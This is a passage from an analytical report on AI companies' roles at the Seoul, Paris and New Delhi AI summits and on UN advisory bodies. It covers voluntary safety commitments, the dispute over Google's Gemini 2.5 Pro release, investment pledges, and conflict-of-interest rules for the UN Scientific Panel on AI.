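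At the close of the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described two planned sets of thresholds. Companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would work together to set thresholds "where risks become severe". The companies had agreed to take account of international agreements that their home governments joined, which might have connected the two sets. But the ministers promised only to develop proposals before the Paris summit, and companies would not have to take these into account unless they became agreements.

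A company could sign at Seoul even if its government did not. Chinese officials attended the summit in person, but China did not join the leaders' declaration or the ministers' statement. Zhipu, a Chinese company, still agreed to the company commitments. Their text repeatedly mentions "home governments" as sources of advice and as recipients of information that a company cannot publish, but it does not require a home government to endorse the summit or approve its company's participation.

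### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May, 14 companies made another set of promises, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. They announced it at the Global AI Forum, a summit side event at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. Six were Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Eight of the 14 had also agreed to the frontier commitments the day before.

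AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) is broader and much weaker. Its companies say they will put risk management policies in place, work on ways to label AI-generated content, collaborate with small firms, offer internships and help developing countries to use AI. They also "commit to sustaining our investment" in advanced models, which they would very likely have continued anyway. The pledge sets no deadline or risk thresholds and includes no promise to withhold a dangerous model. Its promise to foster "an enabling environment for AI" is also hard to check, unlike a commitment to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

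Companies that joined the pledge "recognize" the frontier commitments and say they will work towards responsible development in line with them. This loosely associated a telecommunications firm such as KT with the commitments without requiring it to publish a framework. Cisco joined the pledge later, in August 2024. Lee described the pledge as voluntary.

The pledge suited South Korea's wider agenda, since the country had added innovation and inclusion to the summit's themes and most of the pledge concerns those two. Bletchley's organisers would not have classed most of the Korean companies in the pledge as developers of the most powerful models, but the forum let these companies make a public promise alongside OpenAI and Google.

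### What a signature binds

As in the Anglo-Iranian case, the governments' part in arranging the promises does not make them a treaty, and the text describes them as "voluntary". British officials were reluctant to discuss stronger measures. Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

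The commitments are unlikely to be a contract either. Under English law, for example, a contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange for the other's promise, and both sides to intend to be legally bound. The companies at Seoul promised nothing to one another, and neither government offered them anything in return. If Microsoft failed to publish a framework, neither Amazon nor the British government would have a claim against it.

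Consumer law offers a more promising route, because it can hold a company liable for what it tells the public. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers by claiming to follow a code of conduct and then breaking it, provided the broken commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date might be firm and verifiable enough, though a promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" probably would not be. Proving that customers chose a chatbot because of a summit pledge would be harder. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used a general ban on deceptive practices against companies that broke their published privacy promises, and it could in principle treat safety promises the same way.

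Securities law protects investors, so it matters most for listed signatories such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. A company that told shareholders it was keeping its Seoul commitments when it knew it was not could face a claim if the false statement mattered to the share price. However, American courts often dismiss claims based on general statements about responsibility because no reasonable investor would rely on them. In both areas the legal risk comes from what a company says about its conduct, so a signatory that never mentions Seoul in its marketing or financial reports faces little risk.

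A legislature can also make mandatory what companies had promised voluntarily. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their models. The law applies to these developers whether or not they made commitments in Seoul.

The remaining pressure on companies to keep the commitments is reputational. Several executives and outside experts praised the commitments in the British press release, and a company that ignored them could expect criticism from the same people. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summit's scientific report, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Reputational pressure works best when outsiders can agree that a company has broken a commitment, and the first prominent dispute showed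 how hard it is to agree when no one has the authority to settle the question.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. About a week later Tulsee Doshi, Google's product head for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already tested the model. In April Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it, and Google did not answer that question.

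Google published a short model card, the developer's description of a model and its tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It replaced the card on 28 April with a longer version that mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them, according to TIME.

Members of Parliament took the matter to the British government first. In July 2025 one of them asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements", according to *Google* (2025), a copy of the official record on the website Parallel Parliament. Clark added that the AI Security Institute was in continuing discussions with developers and welcomed Google's latest framework. She did not say whether Google had complied. Her reply largely repeated one from five days earlier to a member who had asked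 whether ministers would raise the question with Google, as Parallel Parliament also shows.

On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 parliamentarians. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The parliamentarians called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and said it lacked the transparency required by paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say who outside the company had tested each model and when.

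A Google spokesperson denied the breach, saying that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as three of the other testers. It also said that it had given the institute the model only after the public release.

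The wording of the commitments partly supports each side. Companies must assess risks before they deploy a model, and Google said it had done so internally. They need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require a separate one for every model, so Google could argue that its answer in August was enough. The text does not define deployment either, which is why the parliamentarians had to ask for a definition. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful than the letter on one point. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the paragraph on assessing risk, and alleges an explicit violation only of paragraph VIII.

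The charge that Google was slow to say whether governments were involved is stronger than the charge about its late model card. Google had promised to explain this, yet it took more than four months to reply when journalists asked. The model card charge is weaker because the companies agreed to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly but set no deadline. Still, calling a model experimental is a poor defence once Google has offered it to all of its free users.

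None of this is a ruling on whether Google complied. The government that keeps the list declined to judge, the parliamentarians had no power to, and Google assessed itself and found that it had complied. Parallel Parliament (2025) records a debate that December in which a member who had asked ministers about the issue did not "completely agree" with them that AI companies were conforming with international agreements. The letter may have influenced Google DeepMind's later decision to give the institute early access to Gemini 3, which the MP mentioned in the question to Narayan. But Google did not have to say so, and it remains on the list.

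## What place did companies have at the larger summits in Paris and New Delhi?

The companies that signed at Seoul had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit. France held that summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the next in New Delhi a year later. Both were far larger than the Bletchley Park summit, which had about 150 participants. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit at the Grand Palais. In New Delhi, the Indian government counted about 600,000 visitors, according to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

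The summits' subject had also broadened. In Paris the organisers moved from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", which largely meant the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A summit about adoption can use chip designers, electricity suppliers, investors and start-ups as well as the few companies that build the most powerful models, which are the only companies needed at a summit about testing those models. Neither host therefore had much reason to keep Bletchley's stated rule for invitations.

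### Preparing the Paris summit

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steering committee that prepared the Paris summit as multistakeholder. The European Commission and EU member states contributed to the committee and its contact groups, according to IEU Monitoring (2025).

In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers said they had involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. The figure of 800 combines companies with civil society, so it gives little idea of how much of the consultation was with industry.

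Seven of the 52 participants in the working group on AI governance were technology companies, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The others were 29 states, six international organisations and ten civil society organisations. Officials from India's technology ministry and the French foreign ministry co-chaired the group, which met for seven months to look for points of consensus and to map the field, from technical standards to public policy.

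Companies in the group had a more clearly defined role than companies are known to have had in preparing the governments' side of the earlier summits. They had months to argue their case, while competitors outside the group had to wait for the summit. But the co-chairs issued the group's statement in their own names, so it did not commit the members to anything.

Hickok and colleagues judge that the Paris working groups had "variable impact" and describe access to the main summit as restricted. They work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and academics, and for a research centre in Delhi. Both organisations want civil society to have a larger role at the summits, but that does not make their description of the access rules less reliable.

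People without an invitation to the Grand Palais could still attend some of the surrounding events. According to SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the summit week began on 6 February and included scientific and cultural events and a business day at Station F, a start-up campus. On 10 February, President Emmanuel Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for visiting heads of state and government, and technology executives were among the guests.

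### Companies as founders and funders

Some companies left Paris as founders, funders or members of new organisations, which neither Bletchley Park nor Seoul had offered them.

Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) at the Paris summit. It aims to give companies free, open-source tools for detecting, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material. Jackson reported in *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* that ROOST had by then raised more than $27 million. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a founding partner.

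Companies joined governments and charitable foundations as funders of Current AI, a partnership that supports AI projects in the public interest. It started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers included the French government, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google and Salesforce.

France also set up the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU. Its early members included 37 technology companies, eleven countries and five international organisations. They agreed to cooperate on measuring and reducing AI's environmental footprint.

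These roles can carry authority, because the people who found or fund an organisation usually help decide how it spends its money. But that authority comes from the organisation's own rules and applies only within it. Google's support for Current AI gave the company no say over the governments' statement in Paris and no seat in New Delhi.

The roles also brought the companies some recognition from governments. Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit* reports that the endorsing governments, in their final statement, mentioned the launch of a platform and incubator for public-interest AI by its "founding members".

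### The Paris statement

The final text from Paris was a declaration like those at Bletchley Park and Seoul, though governments called it a statement. Its opening lists the private sector among the participants, alongside governments, international organisations, civil society and researchers, but only states and international organisations endorsed it.

Sources differ on the number of endorsers. A table in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The law firm Bird & Bird counted 61 countries.

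The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. British officials said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, argued in his speech at the summit for focusing on AI's opportunities and warned that Europe's regulation could hold back innovation.

The United States refused to endorse the final statement of the Paris summit, but American companies still took part, and Google and OpenAI helped to found the non-profit organisation ROOST there. These decisions did not conflict, because the statement placed no obligations on companies, and a company does not need its government's permission to join a non-profit.

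The endorsing governments noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and recognised the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues", according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. France did not ask frontier developers for new safety commitments to follow those made in Seoul.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thanked the French government in a statement at the end of the Paris summit but called the event a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to pay more attention to security risks and to AI's effects on the economy. He also argued that they should enforce transparency about the safety policies that companies had promised at Seoul. He did not ask for companies to have a vote or a right to sign.

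### Working groups and an open exhibition in New Delhi

India had planned its AI Impact Summit for 16 to 20 February 2026, according to PIB, the government's press office, and then extended it by a day. The government built the programme around seven working groups, each of which produced voluntary guidance or a shared platform:

| Working group | Main result mentioned in the states' declaration |
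|---|---|
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about wider access to AI |
| Safe and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |
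| Science | A network of AI research institutions |
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on affordable access to AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses that have worked |

The groups drew on outside help. Carnegie India, the think tank where Singh and colleagues work, was a "knowledge partner" of the group on economic growth and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons. Singh and colleagues therefore have some interest in the summit's reputation, and their praise for its results needs to be read with that in mind.

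India opened the summit to the general public. More than 300 exhibitors had space in ten themed pavilions, according to Singh and colleagues. A company could therefore attend and show its products even if it had never trained a frontier model. The government also accredited events run by outside organisations and included civil society sessions in the main programme. One of the side events, held by Hickok and colleagues, brought together more than 400 experts from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

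But the open format gave visitors little influence over the results. Hickok and colleagues found little connection between what academics and civil society groups discussed and what governments decided. They complain that the summits often resemble trade shows. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, similarly found that New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

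### The leaders' day

On 19 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally inaugurated the summit before heads of state and government and senior executives. Organisers did not admit civil society that day, according to Hickok and colleagues. Security for the more than twenty national leaders present could explain a short guest list, but not why it included company executives and excluded the civil society participants whose sessions the government had put on the main programme.

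The executives took part in the ceremony. After Macron spoke, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced a set of company commitments. According to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he called twelve company representatives to the stage by their first names, beginning with "Sundar, Sam, Dario, Brad" (Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith). Modi then joined them, and a photograph of him holding hands with a row of mostly American executives became the best-known image of the summit.

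Modi also chaired a roundtable with chief executives on the same day. Executives discussed investment, joint research and supply chains with Indian leaders, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). These subjects were much more typical of a trade mission than of the Bletchley Park summit, where leaders and companies had discussed safety testing. The roundtable gave companies access to the host, but it was not part of the negotiations on the governments' declaration, which India published two days later.

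### The companies' two commitments

The text Vaishnaw announced, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, contains two voluntary promises. Digital Watch's garbled transcript of the minister's remarks makes it look as if there were four.

In the first promise, companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and to publish the findings as totals and patterns that do not identify any user. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the purpose is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. The Asia Group says companies are to publish the findings by the next summit.

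Under the second promise, companies will improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings. A model that performs well in English may give poor answers in Bengali or Swahili, and a developer that tests mostly in English may not notice. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw said the aim was for AI to work effectively "across languages, cultures and real-world use cases", especially in the Global South.

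Thirteen developers signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven of them:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States
- Cohere from Canada
- BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket from India

The seven North American companies had all signed at Seoul. The four Indian companies had not, and they gained the most standing because they appeared beside the largest developers at a summit their own government ran. South Korea had done something similar for its companies with the Seoul AI Business Pledge, but in New Delhi the local companies signed the same text as the frontier developers. None of the eleven companies is Chinese. TIME described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

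As at Seoul, it is unclear who wrote the text. Vaishnaw said the companies had "come together to make" the commitments, while TIME and Nolan attribute the announcement to the Indian government, and none of them names a drafter. The commitments would have suited both the government and the companies. India wanted a summit about development and languages, and several companies were already doing much of what they promised. Anthropic had published regular reports on how people use its model Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. Multilingual testing also fits the companies' sales plans. Sarvam launched models for 22 Indian languages at the summit, Cohere launched models covering more than 70 languages, and Anthropic announced work with Indian organisations on locally relevant evaluations.

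Compared with the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi text asks for much less:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16 | 13 |
| Subject | Severe risks from a company's own frontier models | Use of AI in the economy, and its performance across languages and cultures |
| What companies publish | A safety framework | Anonymised findings on how people use their systems |
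| Deadline | The Paris summit | The next summit, for the findings on use |
| Holding back a model | Promised if no safeguard keeps the risk below the company's threshold | Not promised |
| Reporting | No common channel | Expected through existing schemes, such as the Hiroshima AI Process |

The promise made at Seoul to stop could, at least on paper, prevent a company from launching a product. A company can keep both New Delhi promises without delaying or changing any model, because they require it to publish findings and improve its tests but not to act on the results.

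The findings could still be valuable, because companies hold the best data on what people do with AI and a labour ministry cannot get it anywhere else. A report that divides users by occupation and country would help such a ministry far more than a global average. But each company decides how to group its data and can leave out anything unflattering.

The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, gives companies a common, voluntary questionnaire for reporting on their practices. It was losing the attention of the governments that started it. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

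Outside experts were divided on what the companies had agreed to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these appeared in the official outcome. Brakel's criticism of the content is hard to dispute. Russell's hope has less support, since the commitments include no next step towards binding rules.

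### The states' declaration

The governments' New Delhi declaration is separate from the company commitments, and IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, lists them separately. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers call themselves "participants from countries and international organizations". This is narrower than the opening of the Paris statement, which included the private sector among the participants.

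The number of endorsers grew after the summit. On 21 February India announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's final list has 92 names and includes no companies. It consists of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries and then add the two organisations, so their total is two too high.

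The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not endorsed the Paris declaration, both endorsed the one in New Delhi, as did China. The text made this easier by describing its main initiatives as voluntary, non-binding or collaborative. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the American endorsement might nevertheless show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

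The declaration does not mention the companies' commitments. In the section on security, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which could mean the commitments or many other things. The leaders at Seoul, by contrast, had noted the companies' commitments by name.

Some accounts merge the declaration that governments endorsed with the companies' commitments. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* says the declaration emphasizes real-world usage data and strengthening multilingual models. Neither subject appears in the declaration, and both closely resemble the companies' commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, by contrast, describes the commitments as an addition to the declaration.

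The mistake matters when deciding who can be held to these promises. If OpenAI published no usage data by the next summit, it would have broken its promise, but the 90 countries would not have broken any, because no government agreed to collect the data, check it or act on it.

### Announcing investments

Companies also took part in both summits as investors. No summit's rules include this role, but it gives a host government an obvious reason to invite a company and put its chief executive on stage.

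In Paris, 20 large companies, investment firms and start-ups backed a plan to invest €150 billion in European AI over five years, according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). The venture capital firm General Catalyst led the group. Macron separately announced €109 billion of private investment in France. The European Commission's own plan, InvestAI, aimed to mobilise €200 billion by adding €50 billion to the group's €150 billion.

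The European investor group said that it would work with the European Commission, which proposes European laws, to create a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework", beginning with a discussion between the Commission and a select group of chief executives. The investors needed no formal standing at the summit to get this discussion. The 52 members of the summit's governance working group, by contrast, had spent seven months mapping the field.

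The figures in New Delhi were larger and harder to add up. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, according to Nolan. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the commitments at over $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, together pledged $210 billion, but over periods much longer than two years. Several of the large foreign investments were not new either:

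| Company | Investment or project | What was new at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure | The pledge |
| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable energy | The pledge |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 | Little; The Asia Group calls the commitments "pre-existing" |
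| Google | $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Two funds of $30 million each and a climate technology centre; Google had announced the hub in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | 100 megawatts of computing capacity from Tata Consultancy Services | The agreement to be the data centre unit's first customer |
| Anthropic | An office in Bengaluru and a partnership with Infosys | The opening and the partnership, with no amount given |

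Amazon had also promised to spend $35 billion in India by 2030, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. So the frontier developers that signed the commitments included three of the largest foreign investors in Indian AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were also on the stage with much smaller projects, and the size of the larger investments does not show that they secured those companies' places. But an Indian official who wanted to exclude Microsoft or Google from the leaders' day would have had to explain the decision to colleagues responsible for attracting their investment.

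In return for investment, India's 2026–27 budget offered a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use data centres in the country. Singh and colleagues say this created the conditions for some of the announcements at the summit. The US government also supported American companies. Kratsios urged other countries to build their AI on American technology, and during the summit the United States and India agreed on a partnership that promised regulation favourable to growth.

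### How the larger format changed access, speaking and signing

The larger format mostly solved one of the access problems companies had complained about at Bletchley Park. A medium-sized technology company that could not get into the first summit could register for New Delhi, rent a stand and meet officials from dozens of governments. Yet the group closest to the leaders hardly grew, even though total attendance rose about 4,000-fold. The testing statement at Bletchley Park listed ten companies, and Vaishnaw called twelve representatives to the stage in New Delhi. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were in that group both times.

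Civil society had many more sessions of its own in New Delhi than at Bletchley Park, but some of its representatives could attend on the leaders' day only at Bletchley Park.

Companies also spoke more publicly than they had at Bletchley Park, where the roundtables were closed. Executives gave keynote speeches in New Delhi, so outsiders could hear what they wanted from governments. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button" and should not depend on a provider that could withdraw its service. This is both a serious argument about national security and a sales pitch for a French company competing with American ones. The audience for a public speech can notice both, but the conversations at Macron's dinner and Modi's roundtable left no comparable record.

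Companies made their most demanding promises at Seoul, before the summits grew. Those they signed in New Delhi carried little risk or burden for them. According to TIME, the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on AI risks. They also did not replace the Seoul commitments, so the seven companies known to have signed both are still expected to keep their Seoul promises about dangerous models.

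## In what capacity do people from AI companies advise the United Nations?

Executives at the summits appeared under their companies' names, but the United Nations usually takes advice from company employees by appointing them to expert bodies in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General did this for an advisory body in 2023, and the General Assembly did it for the Scientific Panel in 2025. The Security Council instead invites people to speak, and company staff have addressed it under their job titles.

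### The High-level Advisory Body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. He created it on his own authority, so states did not vote on its members. The terms of reference provided for 38 experts and a member to act as secretary. Guterres chose the experts from government nominees and people who answered a public call.

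Five of the 39 members, or about 13 percent, worked for technology companies when he appointed them:

- James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official
- Natasha Crampton, the head of responsible AI at Microsoft
- Mira Murati, the chief technology officer of OpenAI
- Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony
- Nazneen Rajani, a researcher at Hugging Face

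Other members had ties to the industry but did not work for a technology company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Ian Bremmer ran a consultancy that advises companies on political risk.

The terms of reference stated that members would serve in their personal capacity. Six days after the body published its final report, Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI. If the body had still been working, OpenAI would have had no right to send a replacement. But the terms did not specify what members had to disclose about their finances or when they should stay out of a discussion.

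The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, argued in September 2024 that AI was too important to leave to market forces and a patchwork of national and international measures, but it still gave companies supporting roles. Technology companies would help to run an exchange on technical standards, together with standards organisations and civil society, and private donors could contribute to a global fund for AI. The report did not recommend an international agency with powers to inspect or punish companies, although it said that states might need one if the risks became more serious.

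They also proposed a scientific panel whose experts would serve in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Advisory Body was a temporary group that advised the Secretary-General on policy, whereas the Panel is a standing body that reviews evidence for all governments. A company employee on the Panel therefore helps establish the facts governments start from but does not recommend policy.

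### How the UN chose the Scientific Panel

Under the UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people, and the Assembly would then appoint them. He had to consider expertise, gender and geography, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

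The resolution bars employees of the UN system from the Panel but not employees of companies, and it sets no limit on the share of members from industry. The limit on affiliations prevents one company from filling the Panel, but 20 companies with two employees each could in theory take every seat.

The position is unpaid, so a member who works for a company will normally continue to live on that company's salary. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* set an application deadline of 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The United Nations announced that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates.

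Guterres published his list of proposed members on 4 February 2026, and their terms began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but it approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The American delegate, Lovelace, said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The complaint about transparency has some basis, because although the UN published its criteria, applicants and governments could not see how the three reviewing offices had narrowed 2,600 names to 40.

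The European Union and the United Kingdom emphasised the Panel's independence, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. In such a case, a member's employer and government may have much the same interests.

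### Which members have company ties

The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that five of the 40 members (12.5 percent) work for large companies, almost exactly the same share as on the Advisory Body. Six others founded or lead a company, which brings the total to 11, or just over a quarter.

| Member | Nationality listed | Company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
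| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist of Salesforce; also a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank |
| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | Founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | Chief executive of CoastGIS |
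| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | Co-founder of Lelapa AI |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Piotr Sankowski | Poland | Co-founder of MIM Solutions |
| Jian Wang | China | Founder of Alibaba Cloud; has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since 2023 |

The total depends on what counts as a tie. It includes Wang, whose biography lists no current position at Alibaba, but not Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news company Rappler. The biographies are a few lines long and don't cover shares, consulting fees or research grants, so 11 is better treated as a minimum.

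The limit on nationality does little to balance the home countries of members' employers. Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google's American parent company. None of their four employees on the Panel counts as American. Two university professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, hold the two seats available to US nationals. Only universities have so far reached the limit on affiliation. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, and no company has more than one.

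None of the members works for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Representatives of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta sat with the leaders at Bletchley Park, but the members from these companies do quite different jobs. Nickel's biography mentions research on frontier AI. Tadesse works on projects with governments and non-profits, while Barral is an expert in imaging and robotics.

### Disclosure without recusal

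The UN General Assembly requires candidates for the Panel to disclose, when they are nominated, every financial, professional and personal interest that could affect their impartiality. Those who join the Panel must keep this information up to date. These requirements are much more specific than the terms of the Advisory Body, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, or require members with a conflict of interest to leave the discussion.

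Members also have duties as "experts on mission", a legal status that the UN gives to people who work for it without joining its staff. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explained in its preliminary report that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations also forbid these experts to use their position for private gain. Barral therefore may not seek or accept instructions from her employer, Google DeepMind, about what to write, but neither rule would stop her from working on a chapter about the company's products.

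The gap arose because governments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. They did not settle how the Panel would make its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The IPCC (2024) treats circumstances as a potential conflict if they could lead a reasonable person to question an expert's objectivity.

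The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, had earlier proposed a separate industry advisory council for the Panel and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The resolution adopted neither idea.

A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. They called for published declarations and a standing committee with recusal rules. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity. Virginia Dignum was a supporter of the Panel, having sat on the Advisory Body that recommended it.

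The resolution encourages companies, among others, to support the Panel with donations, provided that these are made public. The donors named in the preliminary report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the founder of eBay. None is an AI company. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the Panel had given no amounts or conditions and had not separated cash from in-kind help.

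In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not depend on anyone's employer, so a count of company employees would miss them and the limit on affiliations would not prevent them. Published declarations would at least let outsiders judge how serious they are.

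### How the Panel handled evidence held by companies

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The members had little time, and their task was to review existing research. The resolution lets them consult outside experts informally but gives them no power to demand a company's test results or examine an unreleased model.

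The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI openly acknowledged that it depends on companies. Developers have information about their systems that nobody else can see, and they largely design the methods used to check whether those systems are safe. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without rigorous independent assessment of the kind used in the drug and aviation industries, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

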